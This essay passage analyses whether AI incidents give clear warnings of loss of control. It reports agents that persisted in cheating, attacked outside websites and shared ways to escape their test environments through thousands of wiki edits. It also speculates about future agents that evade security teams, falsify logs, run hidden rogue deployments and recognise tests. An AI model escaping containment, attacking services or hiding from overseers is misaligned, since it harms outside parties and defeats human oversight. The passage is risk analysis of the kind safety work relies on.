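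### What clumsy agents can teach people about careful ones

The July agents show that training can produce persistence and a willingness to collaborate on cheating. These traits could appear in a model with any level of awareness, so they remain relevant to later models. The agents' carelessness about people is a poor guide to how later models will behave. A security team that learned to look for crashed servers and floods of unusual requests would be well prepared for similar agents, but not for agents that also studied the security team.

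A quiet period is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a company changes its training after an incident and believes there is an 80% chance that the new model is safe. A safe model would have a 90% chance of going a year without an alarm. An unsafe model as clumsy as the July agents would have only a 5% chance, so a quiet year should raise the company's confidence from 80% to 99%. But if an unsafe model would be careful enough to have a 70% chance, a quiet year should raise the company's confidence only to 84%.

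The absence of warnings is therefore most reassuring when agents don't understand people. As models gain organisation-level awareness, developers will learn less by waiting for accidents and more by using methods that don't depend on the agent making a mistake, such as reading its reasoning or testing it in situations it can't distinguish from real work. The experiments on models that recognise tests suggest that both methods have limits.

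### Whether there will be a clearer warning

Cotra thinks the July attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control. The agents barely tried to hide from humans, and they wrote their plans in readable English. She expects later agents to pay more attention to people.

A hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company could do much more damage without attacking anyone outside it who would raise the alarm. If its agents also succeeded in falsifying the logs, investigators would struggle to reconstruct what happened. If the agents no longer reasoned in words, people might have to ask another AI system to explain their behaviour, with no way to check the answer.

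More warnings seem likely to follow. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Some of the people who run them will be less careful than OpenAI, and some of the models will be less careful than the best ones. The Leeroy Jenkins argument is strongest in this situation, because a large and varied population of agents is likely to include some that act rashly.

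More incidents have come to light. 80,000 Hours mentions agents that attacked a gym's booking website and an Australian government healthcare site. On 4 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers and ways to escape their test environments. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, although it said they had carried out only "benign tasks".

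Cotra could still be right, since her claim is about how clear the warnings will be, not how many there will be. Careless agents may keep causing public incidents while more capable ones inside the leading companies learn to avoid them. People might then get used to the small failures, or take each successful repair as evidence that the larger problem is under control. Even frequent warnings are useful only if someone looks into them, and the wiki edits were public for weeks before anyone outside OpenAI explained them.
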